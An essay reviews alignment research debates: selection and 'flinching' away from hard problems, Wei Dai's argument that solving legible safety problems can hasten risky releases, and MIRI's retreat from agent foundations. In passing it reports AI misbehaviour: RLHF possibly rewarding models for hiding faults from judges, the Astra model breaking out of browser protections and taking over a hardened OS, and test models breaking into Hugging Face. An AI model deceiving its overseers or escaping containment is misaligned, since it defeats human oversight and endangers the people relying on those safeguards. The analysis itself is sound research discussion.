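None of this depends on which problems matter. If the hard problems are hopeless, like building a perpetual-motion machine, the numbers are still 2 and 32, and the 48 people who gave up on them were right to. If the hard problems decide whether people survive advanced AI, the numbers are the same and the result is a disaster. Wentworth grants this himself, saying it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right ones. The crowd on easy problems therefore can't show that the crowd is wrong. In terms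 of probability,

odds after seeing the crowd = odds before × P(crowd | easy problems are right) / P(crowd | easy problems are wrong)

and the last two probabilities are nearly equal, so the odds barely move. Perhaps importance has some pull, and 30% a year stay on hard problems if those are the ones that matter. Then 4.5 people remain instead of 2, or 12% of the field instead of 6%. The available headcounts are far too rough to distinguish the two.

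The same reasoning undermines a common defence of the mainstream, that so many capable people have chosen it.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select theories in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer and Paul, who plainly represent Yudkowsky and Christiano. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but a loose reading of Paul's leaves some room for it, so Sam adopts that reading. Sam would do this whether or not Paul was right, so a company's endorsement of a safety theory is poor evidence for the theory.

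Funders could weaken the selection of researchers without changing who enters the field. In the comments, someone who helps run MATS hoped to let some trainees explore for one or two years without applying for another grant after six months. Others wanted people to publish their failures, so that Alice would have something to show for her time on ELK. If such measures raised the share staying on hard problems from 20% to 50% a year, 12 or 13 people would remain after two years instead of 2.

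### Turning away

Wentworth's second explanation concerns a researcher's own thinking. Carol also works on ELK and notices that an AI system could tamper with the cameras and other sensors that people rely on. In the extreme case, nobody can detect a problem, so nobody can learn from failures, check a solution or train the behaviour away. She briefly wonders whether some approach could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin and returns to an easier problem within seconds.

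Wentworth calls choosing a problem because it is easy "flinching", and thinks researchers come up with their reasons afterwards. They may assume the difficulty away and insist that the problem is impossible otherwise. They may say that the easier version is still useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, they never question the choice, because the people around them treat their work as useful.

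His only evidence from outside alignment is a workshop on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules. Participants had to work out a whole solution before trying it, and he reports that they very reliably invented assumptions that made the puzzle simpler. That habit is real, but a puzzle has a known solution that exposes the false assumption, and nobody can check Carol's reasons that way.

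The explanation is also hard to test. Wentworth says anyone who loses one excuse will find another, so a good reason for working on something else looks just like a bad one. Serious people defend two of Carol's excuses, as Rohin Shah did for small improvements. Wentworth admits he is being very unfair to the researchers he describes, and apologises to them.

One commenter doubted that flinching was common. Nearly all the alignment researchers the commenter knew, including people at Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center, said they were working on the main problem, and about 90% of them seemed to be doing work that would help with it. If they were flinching, they would have to be avoiding a separate valid argument against each project, which the commenter thought unlikely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent years on the theoretical side of alignment, answered that one false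 belief can keep people from seeing the flaws in many plans. Someone attached to the idea of confining an AI to an isolated computer may decide that no AI will ever be far more capable than people. That belief would also keep them from seeing the flaw in a plan to release AI systems in stages and recall any that misbehave.

Comparing researchers who have secure long-term funding with those who don't could help separate the two explanations. Researchers with five years' guaranteed pay should stay on hard problems much more often if selection is the main cause, but should drift to easier ones anyway if the main cause is flinching. Wentworth doesn't make this comparison.

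### Why the easy problems might be the wrong ones

The diagnosis therefore has to rest on the technical arguments Wentworth points to, which go back at least to his *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, published on 7 July 2022. His most important advice there for marginal researchers was to tackle "Hamming problems", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues why they weren't working on the most important problems in their fields. Wentworth expected most people who weren't already convinced to learn this the hard way. He also criticised people who stay too abstract and never turn their ideas into anything definite.

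Five days later, Soares (2022) published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The main hard bit he meant was the "sharp left turn", which he had described in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects AI systems to start working very well at some point in situations far beyond their training, which would give them the kind of power to reshape the world that humans have and chimpanzees lack. But he does not expect their alignment to carry over with their abilities. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* illustrates this with evolution. The human sex drive worked very well at getting people to reproduce until they became capable enough to invent condoms.

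If Soares is right, a method can work on every model that researchers are able to test and then fail on the first one that matters. He asked how a range of proposals would deal with this, including one to build AI systems that are reliably truthful. Soares replied that nobody yet knows how to direct an advanced AI at something as concrete as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond, so the proposal assumes the hard part is already solved.

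Soares drew a gentler conclusion than Wentworth. He thought the sharp left turn was neglected, but he said that solving it would not be enough, and he praised people working on other real problems.

This argument relies heavily on the evolution analogy. Two commenters on Wentworth's essay disagreed about the analogy, and neither can run the experiment that would settle the question. One argued that training a neural network isn't much like evolution, and that theoretical research built on such comparisons was "a castle in the clouds" until people began experimenting on real models. The other replied that anyone who tries to predict what a superintelligent system will do soon falls back on the same analogies, because nobody has anything better.

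The people who want work on the hard problem also disagree about what it is. Christiano published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. A commenter concluded that most people must have the problem wrong, and that theorists who persist with a doomed approach have probably done as much damage as researchers who choose problems because they are easy. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes both failures. Research can be too concrete to apply to AGI or too abstract to connect with practice in time, and people with different views of the risk will put the same project in opposite categories.

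### Can easy work lead to hard results?

Leo Gao, who a year later defended ambitious interpretability, agreed that much alignment work was streetlighting but did not think the whole field had gone astray. He compared the complaint to how language specialists used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress toward real understanding. The specialists were right about many of the weaknesses, but neural networks still turned out to be a very large advance. Gao reckoned that at least 90% of the papers at a typical NeurIPS are useless for building AGI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. He argued that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people do good work regardless.

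Wentworth accepted this about quality but objected that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. Gao answered that AI had been the same, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale when it came out. This is a good reply, but AI researchers had an advantage that alignment researchers lack. Anyone could train a larger model and see that it performed better, so people could confirm a neglected idea.

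When Gao offered interpretability as work that might lead somewhere, Wentworth largely agreed. He said he would consider it plausibly on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. So his complaint about the field did not extend to dismissing interpretability, one of its largest agendas, as the wrong kind of work.

He was much harsher about four other areas that Gao listed: deliberately misaligned models, research on why neural networks generalise, reward models that hold up under heavy optimisation, and ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people. He called them all "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI much smarter than people, but made a partial exception for singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's work.

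A reader who shared Wentworth's worries complained that he and others kept repeating the general objection without showing how it applied to particular papers. The reader had found that researchers would often discuss how their work might fail, and even change direction, if someone engaged with the details. Wentworth, who had recently written a detailed criticism of AI control, replied that he expected basically nobody to do anything useful as a result of it. He was writing for people who already suspected something was wrong. That may be a sensible use of his time, but it leaves an undecided newcomer with little to check.

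### Physicists, and a place of their own

Somebody who makes progress on a hard problem has results to show funders and no reason to avoid it. Wentworth therefore proposes recruiting people who can make such progress, at about the level of a physics postdoc, instead of the undergraduates who come through university clubs. In the comments he explained that he cared less about raw intelligence than about knowing a lot of applied mathematics. He said people usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools. He has tried training people without this background, and he thinks nothing replaces years of technical study, though much of it can be self-study, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself.

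His main evidence comes from ILIAD, a theory conference where many participants seemed to see ways to approach the core problems. But people who attend a theory conference have already chosen theory and stuck with it. In the retention example, the two people still working on hard problems might both be making excellent progress, but we would learn nothing from that about the 48 who left. One commenter asked whether anyone had given the problems to physics postdocs to see what happened. Another thought the crucial quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein did. If so, a physics doctorate is only a rough guide to who has it, and funders face an awkward choice because people doing good work may have nothing to show for a long time.

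Someone also corrected Wentworth's account of who enters the field by posting figures from MATS. According to these, only about 20% of MATS participants over roughly four rounds had been undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The figures are strong evidence against his description as applied to MATS, but weaker evidence about student groups, since someone might join a group, take the course and name only the course. They also don't show whether MATS participants could make progress on the hard problems.

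Wentworth also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the same rewards don't pull them toward easy work. In the comments, a doctoral student in physics wanted to help but knew of no way in except MATS, and feared that it would lead to streetlight research. One person advised the student to think about the problem from scratch and study the existing field as an anthropologist would study aliens. Another recommended MATS as a chance to argue with people who knew the field, since the student could always drop a useless project afterwards. The first adviser's side replied that the programme would use up the student's motivation and surround them with people who rewarded the wrong things.

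Isolation also has drawbacks. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI once supported, thought MIRI had made solid contributions but had suffered from being something of an echo chamber and paying too little attention to earlier research. A separate community of physicists could easily develop the same problems.

### Objections from a conference organiser and later reviewers

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, replied at the end of December 2024. He was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into what he called an "alignment culture war". He thought it silly to dismiss all mainstream work, and listed research he valued, including SAEs, debate and demonstrations that influence policy. He still considered mathematical work neglected and possibly crucial, but admitted that it might come too late or never produce results. He worried that contempt for everyone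 else would make it harder to win support for theory.

He also passed on a comment from Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach but thinks critics have to show a better result. Shai wrote that beautiful ideas can easily fool people, and that mainstream researchers at least find things in real networks. He also suggested that the mainstream is popular for a good reason, but this argument is weaker, because selection for visible results would make it popular either way.

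One person replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that mainstream safety research is valuable, but so much less neglected than foundational research that an additional researcher adds much less to it. This is a better argument than Wentworth's for a newcomer to work on theory, because it holds even if researchers aren't avoiding hard problems.

LessWrong members review each year's posts about a year later. In January 2026, *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* asked for more thorough reviews of the leading posts, especially critical ones. Thomas Kwa gave Wentworth's essay −4 points, in a review that *Voting results for the 2024 Review* highlighted as particularly interesting. Kwa said the essay was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants and mostly reflected Wentworth's preference for physics-like research. But Kwa agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive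 to believe alignment is easy.

Kwa's main objection was that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to which problems people can solve. Suppose an easy project has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 1 unit, while a hard one would reduce it by 100 units if it succeeded. The easy project is worth 0.5 units on average, so the hard one is better only if its chance of success is above 0.5%. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance in a field this young. Wentworth avoids this difficulty by valuing the easy project at about zero, so that any chance of success makes the hard one better. They therefore disagree mostly about whether the easy work has any value, and Wentworth assumes that it has almost none.

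Another reviewer dismissed the essay as "armchair psychologizing" and found nothing insightful in a proposal to recruit smarter people. A third gave it +4 and praised its accounts of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment, but still thought that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem.

### Advice for people who choose the hard problems

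In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a guide for people who want to work on these problems despite the reasons it first gives against doing so. After about a decade on the problem, Benson-Tilsen thinks it may be harder than anything humanity has ever done. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that stopping research that makes AI more capable matters more than this work, and that finding ways to increase human intelligence would be a better investment.

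Benson-Tilsen's guide warns that working on the most important problems brings less funding, fewer jobs and fewer mentors, which fits Wentworth's account of selection. It recommends doing some more easily understood work alongside these problems and keeping a way out. It also treats flinching more humanely than the other essays do, advising people who don't want to accept these disadvantages to say so instead of taking a related job and straining to believe that it addresses the hard part.

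The most concrete advice is to invent complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI and then work out why each one must fail. A newcomer should do this with perhaps five proposals, do something else for a while, and then return to find the flaws in more, including other people's. Complete proposals are better practice than components because someone designing one component can unknowingly move the difficulty to another. After each failure, the researcher should look for a general lesson, such as a condition that any workable proposal would have to meet, and then try to refute that lesson.

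Benson-Tilsen suggests that newcomers read Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and not much else, and defer to other people as little as possible. This would protect them from the field's fashions, but it would also leave few people to notice their mistakes, which experiments on these problems rarely reveal.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that people who stick to "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are also looking where it is easiest to look, so the advice doesn't lead straight to agent foundations either. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen compared alignment to reaching the Moon with ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around, which will eventually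 produce calculus but takes a very long time. Benson-Tilsen thinks something nobody has thought of yet would get there sooner. When a reader proposed a debate with someone more hopeful about agent foundations, Benson-Tilsen was willing, but called this view of the right method basically a guess.

Time is also the subject on which Benson-Tilsen and Gao come closest to clearly disagreeing. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Benson-Tilsen conceded that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on easy ones and building on the results, but said this would take too long. Someone who expects several decades before superintelligent AI could accept everything else in the guide and still start with an easy problem.

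Someone who thinks only a few years are left may not work on the hard problems either. Benson-Tilsen thinks that really good research on making AI's dangers obvious to others is arguably worth significantly more at the margin than alignment research itself, because it could help slow AI down.

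## Can solving well-understood safety problems do harm?

Wei Dai also ranks making dangers obvious above solving them. He worked out why in November 2025, after feeling bad at the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. This puzzled him, because he had repeatedly asked for more philosophers in the field. He decided that he wanted them to work on problems that the people in charge could not yet see.

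The argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* runs as follows:

1. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while they can see a safety problem that nobody has solved.
2. They may well go ahead despite a problem that they can't see or don't understand.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings the release forward.
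4. That leaves less time for the hidden problems, which few people work on because researchers and funders tend to overlook them too.
5. So work on highly visible problems does little good and may do harm, much as making AI more capable does.

Dai concludes that researchers should first make hidden problems visible. He thinks this is almost as good as solving them, since leaders would then wait for a solution. He prefers it to working on a hidden problem directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise. Once a problem is visible, he thinks people should consider moving on to another, so he may ask researchers to leave an agenda because they have succeeded in drawing attention to the problem.

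Dai was surprised that nobody could point him to an earlier statement of this logic, but *When is AI safety research harmful*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument. It supposes that leaders accept any risk below some threshold, which they set too high because they ignore most of what humanity would lose. Safety research can then bring the risk just under the threshold and trigger a release that is still a terrible bet for everyone else. This version of the argument holds even if leaders see every problem clearly.

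### When the total risk rises

Take an invented company with a finished system that has one visible problem and one hidden one. On release, the visible problem would cause a catastrophe with probability 4%, and the hidden one with probability 20%. If nobody solves the visible problem, the company waits two years, loses patience and releases the system anyway. By then, other researchers have reduced the hidden risk to 12%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

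visible problem unsolved, release in two years: 1 − 0.96 × 0.88 = 15.5%

visible problem solved, release now: 20%

Solving the visible problem removes a 4% risk and still leaves the world worse off. If two more years had reduced the hidden risk only to 18%, waiting would have left a total of 21.3%, and solving the problem would have been right. Write v for the visible risk, h₀ for the hidden risk now and h₁ for the hidden risk after the delay. Solving the visible problem raises the total risk when

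h₀ − h₁ > v(1 − h₁)

For small risks, this means the delay would have reduced the hidden risk by more than the visible problem adds. In Dai's strictest version, leaders never lose patience, so the visible problem never causes a catastrophe. Solving the visible problem early is then harmful if waiting would have allowed any progress on the hidden one.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Extra time lowers the risk only through the safety research done during that time, and nobody has measured how quickly that research reduces risk. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on forecasters' judgements, halving the risk takes 2.9 months if all the computing power goes to safety research. Gan doesn't separate visible problems from hidden ones, where progress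 is probably slower because hardly anyone is looking for them.

### What the hidden problems are

Dai gave no examples at first because he expected readers to dismiss any truly illegible problem. He found legible problems easier to name, such as a model that says it wants to exterminate people.

After many requests, he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had tried over the years to make clearer. Some are purely philosophical, such as how to make decisions and what moral claims mean. Others concern people, such as the worry that the power AI gives them will corrupt their values, or that AI systems will manipulate them without anyone intending it.

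One problem on the list is whether AI systems can do philosophy well enough for people to rely on them. If AI systems take over much of safety research, they will have to answer questions that no experiment can settle, such as what it means to serve people whose values conflict. Unlike faulty code, which a test can expose, a bad answer to a philosophical question may persuade the people grading it, and later systems may be built around it.

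Trying to make AI better at philosophy carries risks too. In the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a reader pointed out that good philosophy takes precise reasoning and skill at noticing confusion, which would also make a model more capable in general. Dai agreed that this was a major risk. He added that making an AI look good at philosophy may be much easier than making it good, which would give people a false sense of security. He would rather pause AI development, with improving AI's philosophy as part of the backup plan.

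Another problem is called "morality is scary". Dai thinks people's moral views often come from contests for status, which exaggerate arbitrary parts of what they value. An AI system that acted on such views could do terrible things while working exactly as its users intended.

One commenter thought most of these questions could wait for AI that accepts correction from people, who could fix its philosophical mistakes later. The commenter conceded that somebody would have to decide what counted as a mistake, and that public pressure could lead people to replace right answers with wrong ones. Another objection was that the longer a problem has gone without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is that no such story exists. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is weak evidence about a problem that very few people have tried to think through.

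### Would leaders wait?

Commenters most often objected to the first step. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose the invented company waits with probability p and otherwise releases the system at once with both problems open. Solving the visible problem then raises the total risk only if

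p(1 − v)(h₀ − h₁) > v(1 − h₀)

With the original numbers, people should solve the visible problem unless the probability p that the company will wait is above about 42%.

Dai replied that the argument could be limited to problems that actually delay a release. This fixes the logic, but the argument then applies to much less work and may not cover the case that prompted the post. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model spec, the document describing how its models should behave. The commenter argued that if Carlsmith didn't work on the spec, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec.

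The objection also weakens Dai's own proposal. If leaders ignore the problems they can see, solving those problems loses no time, but making hidden problems visible gains little. One reader, who had lost faith in persuading leaders of anything unprofitable, argued that investors would press or replace a leader who wanted to slow down, and that companies wouldn't take a full solution to moral philosophy even if someone handed it to them. Dai agreed that markets are a problem, and thinks governments must override them through regulation and international agreements. His strategy therefore depends on officials and voters also understanding the hidden problems, and he admits that his writing has had little reach beyond LessWrong.

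He felt somewhat hopeless about making the whole list clear to the right people. An easier alternative, which came out of a discussion with a reader, is to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so they shouldn't base their decisions only on the ones they can. Leaders could accept this without understanding any item on the list.

### Problems that become visible later

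Dai acknowledges treating visibility as all or nothing for simplicity. In practice, a company may know about a problem but misjudge its size. A commenter argued that trying to solve a partly visible problem is a good way to show people that it exists. Another cited defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. If researchers keep building defences and attackers keep breaking them, the failures are an argument for caution. A failed attempt can thus delay a release that a successful one would have hastened, so it is hard to say in advance which projects to avoid.

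Researchers can often do more about a problem once they can reproduce it in a real model, which is also when other people begin to notice it. Dai compares problems of equal difficulty, but researchers may rarely face that comparison.

One reader thought many safety researchers already followed Dai's logic. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a company about to release an extremely powerful AI system and doing its best to align it, and asked what research he could do now to improve its plan. The reader took this as a search for problems that companies overlook today but will recognise by the time they need the answers. On this reading, Shlegeris and Dai disagree about which problems companies will notice unaided, and Dai is much more pessimistic about the philosophical ones. The reader shared much of Dai's pessimism, and worried that aligning today's kind of model encourages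 everyone to assume that AGI will be the same kind of model.

Dai himself raised another defence of visible work, attributing to Paul Christiano the argument that learning to align current models may be a necessary step toward aligning models that people can no longer check. Dai responded by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on. That doesn't help someone who thinks aligning those later models is the important problem and that working on current models is the only way to reach it.

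### When the solution makes hidden problems worse

John Wentworth, who worries less about false confidence, thinks that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. His main example is RLHF, which trains a model to produce answers that look good to the people judging them. This training removes the model's obvious faults but leaves any that the judges can't detect, and it may even reward the model for concealing them.

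Here solving the visible problem raises the hidden risk itself, say from 20% to 26%. Total risk goes up even if the company would have released the system on the same day, so this argument depends on what models learn rather than on how leaders behave. *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* replies that whether a model learns to deceive its judges is a question for experiments.

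Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's version of the argument because it implies that people should not do something good in case others react badly. Dai answered that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take the idea much further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, a few feet off the ground, asks for chalk. The chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail badly at some point, and a more powerful system would do more damage, a measure that only postpones the first failure makes things worse. This argument would count against much work on hidden problems as well as visible ones. They list several replies, including that safety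 might improve faster than the danger grows and that people can limit the damage from a failure. Most alignment researchers would reject the premise that failure is certain, and Dai's argument doesn't depend on it.

### What held back releases in 2026

Companies did hold models back in 2026 because of problems they could see. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at cyberattacks for general release. The company gave selected partners access and released a safer version in June. According to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, OpenAI then postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, and scheduled its launch for 9 July.

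The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August the company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Further testing confirmed the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. The safeguards had to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

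This fits Dai's first and third steps. A visible problem delayed the release, and the people who built the safeguards presumably made the release happen sooner. OpenAI also slowed down only after its own evaluations showed what Astra could do, which supports the commenters who said that work on a problem can reveal it.

But the delays lasted weeks or a couple of months. At the rate in Gan's scenario, devoting all computing power to safety research for 27 days would reduce the danger by about a fifth, and OpenAI was working mainly on the problem it already knew about. Dai's own list includes the idea that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI can go wrong in so many separate ways. If so, ending a short pause early also does little harm, and the case against working on visible problems is much weaker than the hypothetical two-year delay suggests.

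Other events count against the first step. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models became too powerful to control, arguing that a company that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. In August, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

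Delaying a release doesn't remove the danger either, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during testing. By late November, employees at both companies feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If the companies hold those models back for a year or more because of misalignment, the first step of Dai's argument will look much stronger than it does after the summer's short delays over cyberattacks.

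## Did agent foundations shrink despite calls for more theory?

Some of the problems on Dai's list, such as how to make decisions, belong to agent foundations. That agenda lost its largest employer, MIRI, in June 2024, six months before Wentworth complained that the field avoids hard problems. Funders have since committed far more money to alignment theory than MIRI used to spend, but most of it seems to go to other kinds of theory.

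### Five dollars or ten

Textbook decision theory treats an agent like a video game player, who sits outside the game, considers each possible move and picks the one with the best result. But an AI system is a program running inside the world it acts on, so a full description of that world includes the program. This causes trouble even in a very simple choice, which researchers call the five-and-ten problem.

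Suppose a program called A can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It has the complete source code of its world, including its own code, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it proves that taking $5 would leave it with more money than taking $10, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Let U be the amount it ends up with, and let S be the statement

if A takes $5 then U = 5, and if A takes $10 then U = 0

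The second half looks absurd, but A can prove S:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. A finds it, concludes that $5 is better, and takes $5.
3. U is then 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A does not take $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. A can prove this much by reading its own code.
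6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

So given enough time to search, A proves S and takes the $5. Every step is valid, but A needed to work out what would happen if it took the $10, and logic shows only that it never does. People rarely run into this problem because they can't derive their own decisions from a description of their brains.

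One patch is to make A immediately take any action that it proves it won't take. This blocks the argument in the toy example, but it doesn't explain in general what "if I did something else" means for an agent that is part of the world. Agent foundations researchers want an explanation that also covers agents that are uncertain or must decide whether to trust a successor they are about to build.

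### How MIRI started the programme and ended it

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became its main research focus in 2013.

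From 2017 to 2020, MIRI concentrated on a programme that needed much more engineering than agent foundations. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", which was the first failure MIRI announced. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

By 2023, MIRI's leaders had lost most hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so it made policy and communications its priority. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that MIRI was still best at research.

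In the update, MIRI still promised to expand the research team, and as late as April 2024 it wrote that it was continuing to support technical research. At the end of June, the Agent Foundations team left to work independently. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would give significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as a separate group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella.

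A shortage of money does not explain the decision. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

Some readers thought MIRI's decision to stop funding agent foundations made little sense given its own goals. MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development, and one reader asked what the extra time was for if nobody did the research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

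### Fewer people, or a smaller share?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only eight FTEs under agent foundations if MIRI's ten are excluded. But the people who left MIRI said they would continue on their own, so a list of organisations would not include them.

The list also gives only one staff figure per group. If each group had its listed size from the year it was founded, agent foundations had 17 FTEs in 2022, when McAleese put the whole technical field at about 300. The position in 2025 then depends on what the MIRI researchers did next:

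| | 2022 | 2025, if all ten stopped | 2025, if all ten continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 17 | 8 | 18 |
| Technical field | 300 | 604 | 614 |
| Share | 5.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

The share roughly halved even if nobody stopped, because the rest of the field doubled. It is less clear whether the number of people fell. At least some of the team carried on, since the organisers of a theory conference in August 2025 listed former team member Scott Garrabrant as a confirmed participant. In August 2024, another former member, abramdemski (2024), reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* having been out of a job for a little over a month, with no funding yet. Much of abramdemski's research time in the first half of that year had gone on the process that led to the closure, and then on applications.

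Much of the fall in agent foundations' share of the field came from new groups working on other agendas. McAleese's list has just over 50 groups that started in 2021 or later, and only two of them, Dovetail and Orthogonal, work on agent foundations. So the agenda would have become a much smaller part of the field even if MIRI had kept its team.

### More money for theory

The organisers of ILIAD (2024), the conference that impressed Wentworth, expected more than 100 people. They expected more than 100 again for ILIAD (2025), and planned for 150 to 200 in ILIAD's *Announcing* (2026). Agent foundations is only one of the conference's topics, and many participants work on singular learning theory or on computational mechanics, which studies how much structure a system needs to predict its inputs. A free five-day conference shows that people are interested, but not that anyone pays them to do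 the work.

The clearest new funding for agent foundations is Dovetail's grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dovetail (2025) used it to offer ten-week fellowships to about four to six people, and could extend some of them to a year. One suggested project builds on a theorem that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment.

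A made-up case shows roughly why. A door opens on 70% of attempts, and a very capable agent must choose between making it open at most k times in 100 attempts and making it open more than k times. The agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. As k rises, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 70, so anyone who watches its choices can estimate the probability that the door opens. Dovetail wants to prove the same result for a more plausible set of goals than the one in the original theorem. That would give researchers a reason to expect a model of the world inside any sufficiently capable system, including one made by ordinary machine learning.

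Dovetail was recruiting again in April 2026, when Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the fellowship to mathematicians with or without experience in AI safety.

The British government's programme is much larger. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the first grants from its Alignment Project and put the total funding available at £27 million. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The announcement was on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

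Bringing in theorists was a central purpose from the beginning. Irving (2025), writing for the institute, named complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification as fields it wanted to draw on. The projects it chose to describe in February fit that list better than agent foundations. In one, physicists at Stanford are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. In the project closest to agent foundations, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study rules and incentives for AI systems, including systems that can be designed to forget. Existing economics has little to offer on such systems because human employees can't be designed that way.

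Resolution, which Irving later co-founded, has even more money. It announced $160 million, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so the base alone would have paid for 14 to 20 years of MIRI, though some of it will go to experiments and computing power. Another new institute, RESI, has cryptographers among its founders. It wants to define safety properties precisely and then design systems that provably have them, much as cryptographers define what it means for a message to be secret before they build a cipher.

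Most of these researchers are asking how training works, how people can supervise AI systems, or what guarantees are possible for a particular design. MIRI's researchers were asking what a rational agent is. The answers may depend on each other, but a newcomer who wants to work on the five-and-ten problem still has very few places to apply.

### Why so few people joined

Vanessa Kosoy partly blames MIRI's despair. Replying to Wentworth, she argued that MIRI had started and promoted the agenda, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. She said its pessimism also led people to reason that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed whatever they worked on, so they might as well assume it was wrong and do something else. Kosoy still thinks any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations. She also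 thinks MIRI was overconfident, because people who understand AI and agency so poorly should be uncertain about how badly things will go.

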